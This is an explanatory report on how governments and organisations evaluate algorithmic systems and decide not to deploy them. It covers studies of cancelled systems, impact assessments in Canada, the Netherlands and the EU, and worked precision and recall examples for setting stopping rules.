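# When organisations evaluate an AI system and decide not to deploy it

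## What counts as a decision not to deploy, and what the known cases look like

Public bodies and companies often evaluate an AI system before they rely on it. They may write down its likely effects on people, run it on old records, or let staff try it on live work for a few months. Sometimes they decide, after some evaluation, not to put the system into regular use, which is called non-deployment.

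The police in the Swiss canton of Solothurn decided not to deploy PRECOBS, software that predicts where the next burglaries will happen, after watching two other cities use it and evaluating it themselves. They saw no clear benefit and no savings, and the price was too high for their strained budget. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) includes the case in its list of 61 government systems that were paused or cancelled.

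Newspapers use much the same words for two other outcomes, withdrawal after use and general bans. A withdrawal ends a system that was already in regular use. In 2018 the Swedish government switched off a system that checked whether people on a certain unemployment benefit were meeting their obligations, and that warned them or withheld payments if not. A review had found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong, but by then the errors had already affected claimants. A general ban, such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by its police and other city agencies, rules out a whole class of technology whether or not the body concerned has ever evaluated a product.

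A project may also lapse. Quebec's government planned a feasibility study and a business case for a chatbot on its main website, with a first version due in December 2026. According to CTV News' *Quebec scraps AI and automation projects in the public sector*, officials never produced either document, because the project "was not prioritized". Nobody seems to have evaluated the chatbot and rejected it, although the ministry now calls it scrapped. Two automation pilots in the same programme come closer to a decision not to deploy, because they ran, gave inconclusive results and went no further.

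Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. The German state of Baden-Württemberg ran PRECOBS in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe from 2015 to 2019, and Redden and colleagues describe this both as a trial and as a system the state "stops using". Four years of predicting real burglaries is hard to tell apart from use. In Ottawa, the police tried a facial recognition system for three months, found some benefits and dropped it without giving a reason. That fits the definition of non-deployment, but an outsider can't tell whether the evaluation affected the decision. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* describes deliberate decisions to end pilots, but the stated reason was a change of priorities and had little to do with how the pilots performed.

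### Where a project can stop, and on what numbers

Someone first proposes a use for an AI system, and officials may write an impact assessment, which examines the system's expected effects on people and their rights. The organisation then builds or buys the system. It can test the model on past cases whose outcomes are known, which affects no one. A pilot goes further by trying the system on real, current cases for a limited time. The organisation then decides whether to roll it out. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a welfare screening model, and then abandoned it.

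A gate is a fixed point where a project needs a recorded decision before it may continue. An organisation can put a gate at any of these steps, or at none. People disagree about whether gates change outcomes or mostly formalise what managers already wanted.

Whoever decides at a gate needs a comparator to measure the system against, usually the existing human process. In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 applications, of which 50 contain a serious error. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that truly have the property in question, is 5%. The office has its caseworkers and a model each pick out applications to investigate.

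| | Caseworkers (comparator) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 24 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 36 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 26 | 20 |
| Precision (rightly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 40% | 30% |
| Recall (rightly flagged ÷ all true errors) | 48% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, and recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. The model has higher recall and lower precision. It catches six more errors and puts 34 more blameless applicants under investigation. Whether the extra errors caught justify the extra investigations can't be calculated, so two honest officials could read this table and decide differently.

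Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model is right about 910 of the 1,000 applications, or 91%, but a model that never flagged any would be right about 95% of them. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 applications in 1,000 contained an error, and the model stayed just as good at telling the two groups apart, it would flag about 6 correctly and 73 wrongly, and its precision would fall from 30% to about 8%. This is a persistent problem for systems meant to predict rare disasters.

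Los Angeles County had a similar problem in 2014. Its child welfare department worked with the software company SAS on AURA, which scored how likely a child was to come to tragic harm, and tested it on past reports of abuse and neglect. Redden and colleagues report that a "95 percent false positive rate" caused alarm. That term normally means the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags (70 of 950 in the table, or 7%). At 95% on that definition, AURA would have flagged nearly every family, so the figure probably means that 95% of the flags were wrong, a precision of 5%. Michael Nash, who reported on the project for the county's Office of Child Protection, worried that so many false alarms could overwhelm the people responding to them. He also objected that SAS's model was a closed box. The county dropped AURA, though Nash recommended that the department keep exploring predictive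 methods.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab, a research group, did the study of 61 cases with review and support from the foundation Carnegie UK. The researchers asked academics and civil society groups which paused or cancelled systems they knew of in their own countries. They also ran keyword searches of press reports, government documents and organisations' websites. The search covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 33 of the 61 cases come from North America. The researchers then examined twelve cases in detail, four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, and interviewed 23 people. They finished collecting in September 2020 and published two years later, so the study has no cases from the years in which governments began trying out large language models.

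Of the 61 cases, governments stopped 3 systems during development or investigation, 9 after a pilot or test, and 31 after implementation or use. The other 18 are pre-emptive bans or moratoria. Only the first two groups are plainly non-deployment, which makes 12 of the 61 cases, or 12 of 43 without the bans and moratoria.

Redden and colleagues put the share of pre-emptive stops much higher, at about half, and treat it as a sign of careful government. They reach that figure by adding the bans to the early stops (3 + 9 + 18 = 30). That seems generous, because a city council can outlaw facial recognition without evaluating it. The researchers also warn that police in some of these places may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI, which sells searches of a huge database of faces. If so, the "pre-emptive" ban ended actual use. Facial recognition also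 inflates the count by subject, accounting for 17 of the 32 cases in policing and law.

The researchers also recorded what influenced each decision.

| Factor recorded by Redden and colleagues | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
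| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The categories overlap, adding up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per case. The most common factor was officials' doubt that the system did its job. *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), Carnegie UK's announcement of the study, stresses community opposition, legal action and investigative reporting, which also commonly preceded cancellations. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action are city ordinances banning facial recognition or predictive policing. The researchers found ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was pending, and in one the government gave way before the court hearing.

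The evidence of outside pressure is clearest for systems already in use. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. The study doesn't give the same breakdown for the 12 early stops.

Some of the causal labels are less certain than others. The researchers relied on published material for most of the 61 cases, and they say that a court order is easy to identify as a cause but the influence of press coverage is not. When the Los Angeles police gave up PredPol, a predictive policing product, in April 2020, the police chief cited pandemic budgets and a campaign coordinator credited the campaign, and both could be right. The collection also includes systems that most people wouldn't call AI, such as Canada's Phoenix payroll system and a health records project in the Australian state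 of Victoria. Nobody knows how many systems governments evaluated over the same years, so the 12 early stops could be a large share or a tiny one.

### How pressure from outside ends a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines the sequence of events in algorithm abandonment rather than the list of causes. It defines abandonment as a decision, by people with authority over a system, to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. This definition is broader than non-deployment because it includes systems already in use. It is also narrower because it excludes systems dropped for being useless or expensive, so Solothurn's decision on PRECOBS would not qualify.

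The study drew on research articles, three databases of AI incidents, web searches and conversations with experts, and selected 40 campaigns with enough public material to build a timeline. The owner had abandoned the system in at least one place in 24 of them, and the system was still in use in the other 16. The study derived six phases from the timelines, though cases can return to earlier phases or skip some.

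The process begins with discovery, when outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Critics then gather evidence, a stage called diagnosis. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed care-allocation algorithm would affect them. Dissemination follows, as critics spread the findings through protests, social media or the press. This tends to lead to dialogue, a public argument with the system's owner. Owners often start by denying the problem. A vice-president of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, Tessa, and later retracted the accusation. At the decision stage, the owner repairs the system, leaves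 it alone, or abandons it by choice or under legal compulsion. Johnson and colleagues call the aftermath "death", which covers any redress for past decisions and the system's possible return elsewhere.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems themselves. Challenging a system in court took years and a lot of money. Lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that set their clients' care budgets.

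The account fits some cases well. Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a child maltreatment model two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. But Johnson and colleagues found campaigns because they set out to study them, and they suspect that owners also had undisclosed reasons, such as money or pressure from shareholders. Their work provides little evidence about departments that test a model quietly and decide by themselves that it isn't good enough. It does suggest that announcing plans before launch helps, because some owners who did so, as in Missouri, gave the system up before it could hurt anyone.

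### The stops that nobody announces

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) separates non-development (deciding not to build a proposed system) from abandonment (stopping the development or use of one). Its cases come from two very different places.

The study first searched AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or similar response, and 91 of those were actual abandonments of an AI system. In 77 of the 91 (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. The study then surveyed practitioners and received 28 usable responses, which yielded 12 abandoned projects. Nine of these, however, ended at or before model evaluation, and only one is listed as ending at deployment.

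The reasons differ as sharply as the stages. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 incident cases and resource constraints to 4. In the survey, problems in development such as poor data or weak performance were a factor in 14 of 17 projects, resource constraints in 9 and ethical concerns in 3. The 17 include five projects that respondents thought their organisation should have stopped but did not. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead. The survey covered only 12 stopped projects, reported by volunteers who answered an open call, so it is weak evidence of how often anything happens. But the contrast with the incident database is so large that it is hard to attribute to chance, and it is in the expected direction, because incident databases collect scandals and a system that never ran has had little chance to cause one.

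There are also ordinary reasons why projects stopped early leave few traces. Chappidi and Singh point out that these projects get fewer resources and less formal documentation, and that practitioners were more willing to talk about projects that went ahead. Johnson and colleagues found that even when organisations stopped a project publicly, relatively few published their reasons.

Decisions to drop a system often become known only because someone asks. Redden and colleagues learned only through anonymous interviews for another project that UK councils had dropped two "risk-based verification" systems for benefit claims. Durham police confirmed in response to a freedom of information request that they had ended HART, a tool for assessing offenders, but would not disclose who had ordered this. According to Tech Monitor, The Guardian found out through information requests that six prototypes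 for the UK welfare system had been dropped, including two that the welfare department had presented as successes.

Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of algorithms, but so far these mostly list systems in use. The Dutch government's register held 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), and many municipalities had published none. On one page of ten recent entries, nine had the status "In use" and one "In development". The way departments fill the register helps explain this. The prime minister's department, the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, based its single entry on an inventory of algorithms in use, which would not have included a model it had tested and rejected.

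Counting only decisions not to deploy leaves out many projects. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that most recorded government AI uses in the European Union are still in pilot or development, and that moving beyond the pilot appears to be hard, although the share that does so has been rising.

The United States is a partial exception. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and FedScoop notes that it includes pre-deployment projects, pilots and retired systems as well as active ones. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, MeriTalk counted 138 uses deployed, 21 in pilot, 136 in pre-deployment and 72 retired. The department defines a retired use as one from the previous year's list whose "development and/or use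 has since been discontinued", according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That definition covers rejected pilots, forgotten prototypes and tools that staff had relied on for years, so the label alone doesn't show which of the 72 were ever deployed.

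## Written impact assessments before a system is built or bought

A project is easiest to stop before anyone has built or bought anything. At that stage officials have no test results, so they base their decision on a written account of what the system would do, whom it would affect and why they want it. Canada's federal government turns that account into a score. The Dutch government has a guided discussion, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data, and the EU's AI Act adds an assessment of fundamental rights.

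### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into live use. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make the decision.

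The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) lists the maximum score for each area.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project (including reasons for automating) | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 |
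| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

Data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, while the algorithm itself accounts for only 15. A very simple set of rules can therefore receive a high risk score if it uses sensitive personal data and affects people's income or health.

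The department adds up its risk answers to get a raw impact score and its mitigation answers to get a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, in practice 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage, sets the impact level. Up to 25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a project has a raw score of 140 out of 169. That is 83%, so level IV. With 62 points for mitigation its score falls to 119, or 70%, and it moves down to level III. With 61 points it stays at level IV. The level matters because each one brings its own requirements, of which these are the main ones in the directive's 2023 text:

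| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
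| Staff training | None | Documentation only | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official. In the example, a single mitigation point on a questionnaire that the department fills in itself determines whether the project needs approval from ministers or from inside the department, and whether it needs two reviewers or one. The government has since amended the directive. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the approvals for levels III and IV and adding approval by an assistant deputy minister, one rank below the deputy head, for levels I and II.

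No score automatically rules out a system. A project that scored 100% could still go ahead if it met the level IV requirements and the Treasury Board approved it. The Board can refuse, but its ministers have to use their own judgement to decide whether a system is unacceptable.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should pick the lowest-scoring option. On the risk questions, not knowing therefore lowers the score. This could matter a good deal the first time a department completes the questionnaire, at the start of the design phase, when it may not have chosen its data or its model. The department has to complete the questionnaire again just before launch, when it should know the answers but will already have spent the money.

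Expert reviewers provide some check on this. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they first compare the department's answers with the documentation. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model. But the department chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason, so they can delay a project but not veto it. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so the reviewers' main leverage is the risk of embarrassing the department.

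The questionnaire is also a poor way to judge whether a department should automate at all. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed "Reasons for Automation" among the directive's challenges. The current questionnaire covers those reasons, but they share the project area's 22 points with three other topics, so even a very weak case for automating could change the total only modestly.

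Canada requires departments to publish the final results of an assessment before a system goes into production, but the directive excludes systems in test environments. A department that completes the questionnaire at the design stage and drops the project because of the results therefore does not have to publish them. Under the 2024 proposals, a system would count as in production if its test outputs affect real clients, which would bring many pilots under the rules. Another proposal, in the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, would require a senior official to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Neither proposal would reveal projects dropped before testing began.

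### How FRAIA works

Utrecht University developed FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A mixed team of lawyers, data specialists, managers and others is meant to discuss a list of questions and write down the answers it agrees on. The assessment doesn't produce a score. The 2021 version, which both evaluations of the tool examined, has 57 questions in four parts.

In part 1 ("why?", 8 questions), the team sets out the problem the algorithm should solve, the goal, the public values involved, the legal basis and who is responsible for what. Part 2 ("what?", 23 questions) covers the input data, including whether they are representative and what bias they might contain, and then the algorithm itself. Part 3 ("how?", 19 questions) covers the algorithm's use, including its effects on citizens, how open the organisation can be about it, and what auditors and supervisors can do if something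 goes wrong.

Part 4 has only 7 questions, but the other parts mostly prepare for it. The team names the fundamental rights that the algorithm affects, such as privacy or equal treatment, finds the specific laws that protect them and judges how serious the interference is. It restates the goals and considers whether the algorithm can achieve them. It then assesses necessity, asking whether the organisation could reach the same goal in a way that interferes less with people's rights, perhaps without an algorithm. Finally, if the algorithm works and no less intrusive option would achieve the goal, the team judges proportionality, or whether the benefit is worth the remaining harm.

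The invented benefits office from the previous section shows the difference between these last two steps. To assess necessity, the team would ask whether a clearer application form could prevent errors without investigating anybody. If not, it would assess proportionality by deciding whether catching six more errors with the model justifies 34 more wrongful investigations. FRAIA usefully requires the team to write down its reasons, but it sets no limit on how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each error caught.

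### Fifteen pilots and no recorded stop

In 2023 the interior ministry paid for pilots of FRAIA to get organisations using it and to collect feedback. In each pilot, a facilitator guided an organisation through the assessment's questions about one of its own algorithms. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen of these pilots, one of which was unfinished at the time of writing. Utrecht University guided eight and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided seven. The participants included the tax administration, the military police, two provinces and several municipalities.

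The ministry first invited only municipalities. Too few applied, so it opened the pilots to other government bodies, but it still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations didn't know FRAIA or saw no urgency. Others had no suitable algorithm in mind, or had one but no colleagues willing to review it. Several wanted to take part but had no staff free until 2024.

The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with three to twenty participants. Sceptics were pleasantly surprised, and participants liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions. But they found the process slow and some questions irrelevant or unclear, and many could not tell when an answer was good enough. Some external developers warned that they would have to bill clients for the extra time.

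Writing about the pilots, Straatman and colleagues say: "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." They worry that organisations will treat it as a box to tick and write whatever answers allow them to proceed. In their view, an organisation has reason to change or stop an algorithm if the team concludes that it is unnecessary or does disproportionate harm to people's rights, but finding no such problem does not by itself show that the organisation should go ahead.

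This position is sensible but hard to hold consistently. A page later, the same report calls FRAIA "ultimately a fundamental rights test" and suggests it can play an important role in a go/no-go decision when a project is nearly finished. It also recommends that organisations settle beforehand whether the completed document will inform such a decision and who will make that decision. Not all participants had thought about the purpose before they started, and for some the pilot ended up as an introduction to the tool.

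In their findings, Straatman and colleagues mention no organisation that dropped its algorithm after a pilot. They come closest when they say that in some cases the discussion revealed ethical problems so serious that the case "had to be reviewed with the responsible parties", but they don't say what those parties decided.

The absence of stops means little, because the pilots were unlikely to produce any. Almost all the participants brought an algorithm they had already developed or deployed, and they chose the case themselves, which made a very controversial one less likely. Utrecht University usually did not see the completed documents, and the facilitators collected feedback about the process soon after the sessions, too early to learn what became of each system. The university had also designed the tool, so the positive reactions it gathered deserve some caution.

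Impact assessments are hard to time, a problem one developer described as a catch-22. Early in a project, too much is unclear for the team to answer the questions properly. Later, as Straatman and colleagues note, the team ends up discussing choices the developers made weeks or months before. Canada deals with this by requiring its questionnaire to be completed twice. The 2021 version of FRAIA gave organisations little guidance on when to use it.

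### Ten completed assessments

The pilots show how people felt about the discussions. The best evidence of what they wrote down comes from Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, who evaluated ten completed FRAIAs for the interior ministry. They rated the 570 answers as complete, sufficient or incomplete, except for some that they could not rate, mostly because the text was unreadable. They also interviewed the organisations.

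Their ratings measure what they call internal quality, meaning whether an answer addresses the question and whether the document is consistent. They could not check whether the answers were true, so an organisation could get full marks for a well-argued description of a system that works quite differently.

By that standard, four of the ten were of high quality, with full and reasoned answers to most questions. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The ratings for each part were as follows:

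| Part | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

About 30% of answers were incomplete, weighted by the number of questions. The teams did best on part 3, much of which involves describing how they will use the system. They did worse on the questions about the data and the algorithm, and on the rights assessment, which is the main purpose of the exercise.

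In three of the ten documents, Blijden and colleagues could not work out what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, so nobody could judge whether it was necessary. Four documents gave an inadequate legal basis. Teams often answered questions about bias by describing data quality, although clean data can still be biased, and some explained who checks the quality of the data without saying what the check had found. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several answered "very open".

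Necessity was the weakest step in part 4. Teams often did not examine alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some argued that the algorithm was effective because it improved on the old way of working, but offered no evidence that it could achieve its goal. This is a serious gap if FRAIA is to stop bad projects, because the necessity step is where a team would most naturally discover that it doesn't need the system.

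Part of the problem was a lack of expertise. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford advice from an outside specialist. Participants also tended to argue from their own organisation's interests, and sometimes drifted into discussing how the algorithm would benefit people's rights. The teams were judging their own projects, and each organisation decided for itself whether its answers were good enough and whether the algorithm violated anyone's rights.

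Even a well-argued document might not affect the decision. The interviews showed that not everyone knew whom the document was for, and that organisations had not always built FRAIA into their wider decision-making. Those organisations had no gate, in the sense used in this report, because it was unclear how the assessment's conclusions should count. Most respondents also had no clear rule for when to start a FRAIA, and often decided ad hoc.

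Respondents also said the assessment can come too late. The first questions in part 1 were hard to answer because nobody had properly discussed why the organisation wanted to do things this way, and the algorithm already existed by the time they did the FRAIA. Organisations that assessed an algorithm already in use compared it to catching up on overdue maintenance. They thought the FRAIA had more influence on systems still in development, where more could be changed.

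Blijden and colleagues' interview list included a question about whether the organisation had ever completed a FRAIA and then concluded that it could not deploy the algorithm. They published no answers to it. They had promised not to identify participants, and with only five organisations, a single example might have revealed who took part. The two main evaluations of FRAIA, which cover 25 assessments between them, document no case of non-deployment, but neither proves that there were none.

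All five organisations nonetheless said that FRAIA had helped them start a conversation about ethics that they had rarely or never had before, and had made staff more aware of how algorithms affect people. Blijden and colleagues argue that the written assessment can understate this benefit, because good points made in discussion aren't always written down. It can also overstate the benefit, when one specialist writes an excellent assessment in an organisation that otherwise pays little attention. Their argument seems right, and it is a reason to keep holding the discussions. But awareness is much harder to observe than a decision, and the people reporting it had spent from a week to a year and a half on the process.

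The sample is small and probably makes assessments look better than they typically are. The ministry invited dozens of organisations and five responded. These may have been the ones already interested in the subject or confident in their work, and Blijden and colleagues warn against generalising from them. But all ten assessments used the 2021 version, and a revised FRAIA came out in February 2026, too late for the evaluation to consider. Blijden and colleagues recommended a shorter tool focused on part 4, and a quick preliminary scan to check whether a project needs the full assessment.

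### Data protection assessments and the duty to consult

The five organisations also handed over six privacy assessments, which were consistently better than the FRAIAs. All were completed reasonably well to excellently, and nearly all the answers included extensive reasons. The same organisation could produce a thorough privacy assessment and a hasty FRAIA. Blijden and colleagues attribute the difference to organisations knowing data protection law better than human rights law and having guidance from the data protection authorities to turn to.

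The best-known privacy assessment is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry one out before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The law's examples include systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Many of the systems in this report would need one, such as models that help decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate.

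In a DPIA, the organisation must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures it will take against those risks. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and should seek the views of the people affected where appropriate.

The DPIA overlaps heavily with FRAIA, and organisations complained about answering the same questions twice. But a DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, while FRAIA also covers harms with other causes. For example, a system could handle personal data lawfully and securely and still send inspectors to the wrong neighbourhoods.

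If a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 of the GDPR obliges the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it begins the processing. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. UK law contains a similar duty to consult. Consultation brings in an outside body that can block the system before launch, which happens only at level IV in Canada's system and not at all in FRAIA.

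The weakness in the duty to consult is that the organisation itself judges whether a high risk remains. If it concludes that encryption, access controls and human review reduce the risk enough, it doesn't have to consult the authority, which may never hear of the project. An organisation that expects an unfavourable answer has a reason to be optimistic about its safeguards. It can also change or drop the plan without consulting, and the authority will have no record of that decision.

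### The assessment in the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act creates a separate duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before certain high-risk AI systems go into use. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the company that sells it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott and colleagues, 2025) says the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance.

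The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, as Scott and colleagues report, and Blijden and colleagues also give August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 27. For uses such as welfare and credit scoring, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of the results, but does not need the authority's approval to proceed.

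Unlike part 4 of FRAIA, this list does not require the deployer to compare the system with a less harmful alternative or to weigh its benefits against its harms. A deployer could complete the list without considering whether it needs the system. Blijden and colleagues suggest that Dutch organisations could use an adapted FRAIA to meet the new duty. Those organisations would then still have to consider whether the system is necessary, a question that many of the ten teams only partly answered.

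## Setting a stopping rule and testing on past records

A written assessment can explain what a system is for but can't show how well it works. The cheapest way to find out is to test it on past cases. The results are usually mixed, and a team that has spent a year on a model can nearly always find something encouraging in them. A stopping rule guards against this by stating in writing, before the test, what result will end the project.

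### What to decide before the test

The team first has to choose the outcome the model will predict. This is often difficult because what officials care about, such as harm to a child, may not appear in their records. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020) explored four possible outcomes for a child welfare screening tool in Douglas County, Colorado, before choosing the child's removal from home within 24 months. Even a well-studied outcome can have several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same patients using three standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's precision ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%.

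The team also has to choose what to compare the model with, usually staff decisions in the same cases. It has to set a minimum for both precision and recall, because a model can easily meet one of them alone. For example, a model that flags everybody has a recall of 100%. Bristol City Council told The Bristol Cable (2021) that its model for child sexual exploitation had a precision of around 80%, so roughly 90 of the 450 children it had flagged may have been flagged wrongly. The precision figure doesn't show how many exploited children the model missed.

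To help choose the minimum precision, an organisation can compare the good a right flag does (G) with the harm a wrong flag does (H). Flagging people does more good than harm if precision × G is greater than (1 − precision) × H. A minimum of 75% makes sense if a wrong flag does three times as much harm as a right flag does good. A minimum of 15% would make sense only if a right flag did almost six times as much good as a wrong flag did harm.

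Hospitals have used different precision thresholds for different predictions. In *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life*, clinical stakeholders required 75% precision from a model that predicts which inpatients are likely to die within 60 days. For sepsis, Dutta and colleagues counted 15% or more as high precision. The difference seems reasonable, because doctors can check a patient for sepsis fairly quickly, while a mistaken forecast of death could change the direction of a patient's care.

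A strict threshold suits systems whose mistakes could seriously harm the people flagged, for example by triggering a fraud investigation or a visit from child protection staff. It also suits systems that would be hard to remove later. A loose threshold suits systems that lead only to an offer of help, or that replace a very poor existing process. A loose threshold can also make sense at this early stage because there is very little reason to continue with a model that fails an easy test. Passing an easy test proves much less, so an organisation that sets one should plan a harder test before launch.

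Finally, the rule should state who decides and what happens if the system fails the test. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the decision to the clinical team, who know how false alarms affect their work. Their judgement is probably more reliable than the developers', though they may care less about the effects on patients or other departments. If nobody has specified what follows a failure, it will probably lead to another round of development and another test. A team could reasonably allow one more attempt if it uses new data and keeps the same threshold.

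### Why a good model can fail on the full population

Suppose a team runs a model with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% on 10,000 cases.

| | Half the cases are true | 5% of the cases are true |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 500 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of true cases) | 3,000 | 300 |
| Other cases | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly flagged (20% of other cases) | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Precision | 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 75% | 300 ÷ 2,200 = about 14% |

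The model tells cases apart equally well in both columns. Precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f), where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. When true cases are rare, even a small false positive rate across the many other cases can produce more wrong flags than there are true cases.

A team can easily test a model under the conditions in the left-hand column and deploy it under those in the right-hand one. Developers often build a data set with equal numbers of true cases and other cases, because a model learns little from only a few true cases. A benefits office might also test its model on files that investigators had already flagged as suspicious, then run it on every applicant. To reach a precision of 65% at a base rate of 5%, with the same recall, the model's false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.7%.

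*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* avoided this mistake by using 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays from primary care patients at a UK centre. Of these X-rays, 1.6% were from patients with cancer. The commercial software flagged 61% of the cancer cases and about 17% of the others. Those rates are slightly better than the ones in the invented example, but precision was only 5.6%. If half the X-rays had been from patients with cancer, the same rates would have given a precision of about 78%.

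Base rates can also shift between the test and real use. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that patients deteriorated after 20.3% of the X-ray exams in its test on past data, but after only 10.1% when the system ran on new patients in May and June 2020. For a model with the error rates in the table, that change would lower precision from 43% to 25%. The new data also included only 38 exams followed by deterioration, so a measured recall of 60% would be compatible with a true figure from about 45% to 75%.

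The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between groups. If the model in the table has identical recall and false positive rates for two groups, but the base rate is 5% in the first and 10% in the second, its precision will be 14% for the first and 25% for the second. Flagged members of the first group are therefore more likely to be blameless. An organisation that promises "equal treatment" without saying which rate it will equalise can usually find one afterwards that looks fair.

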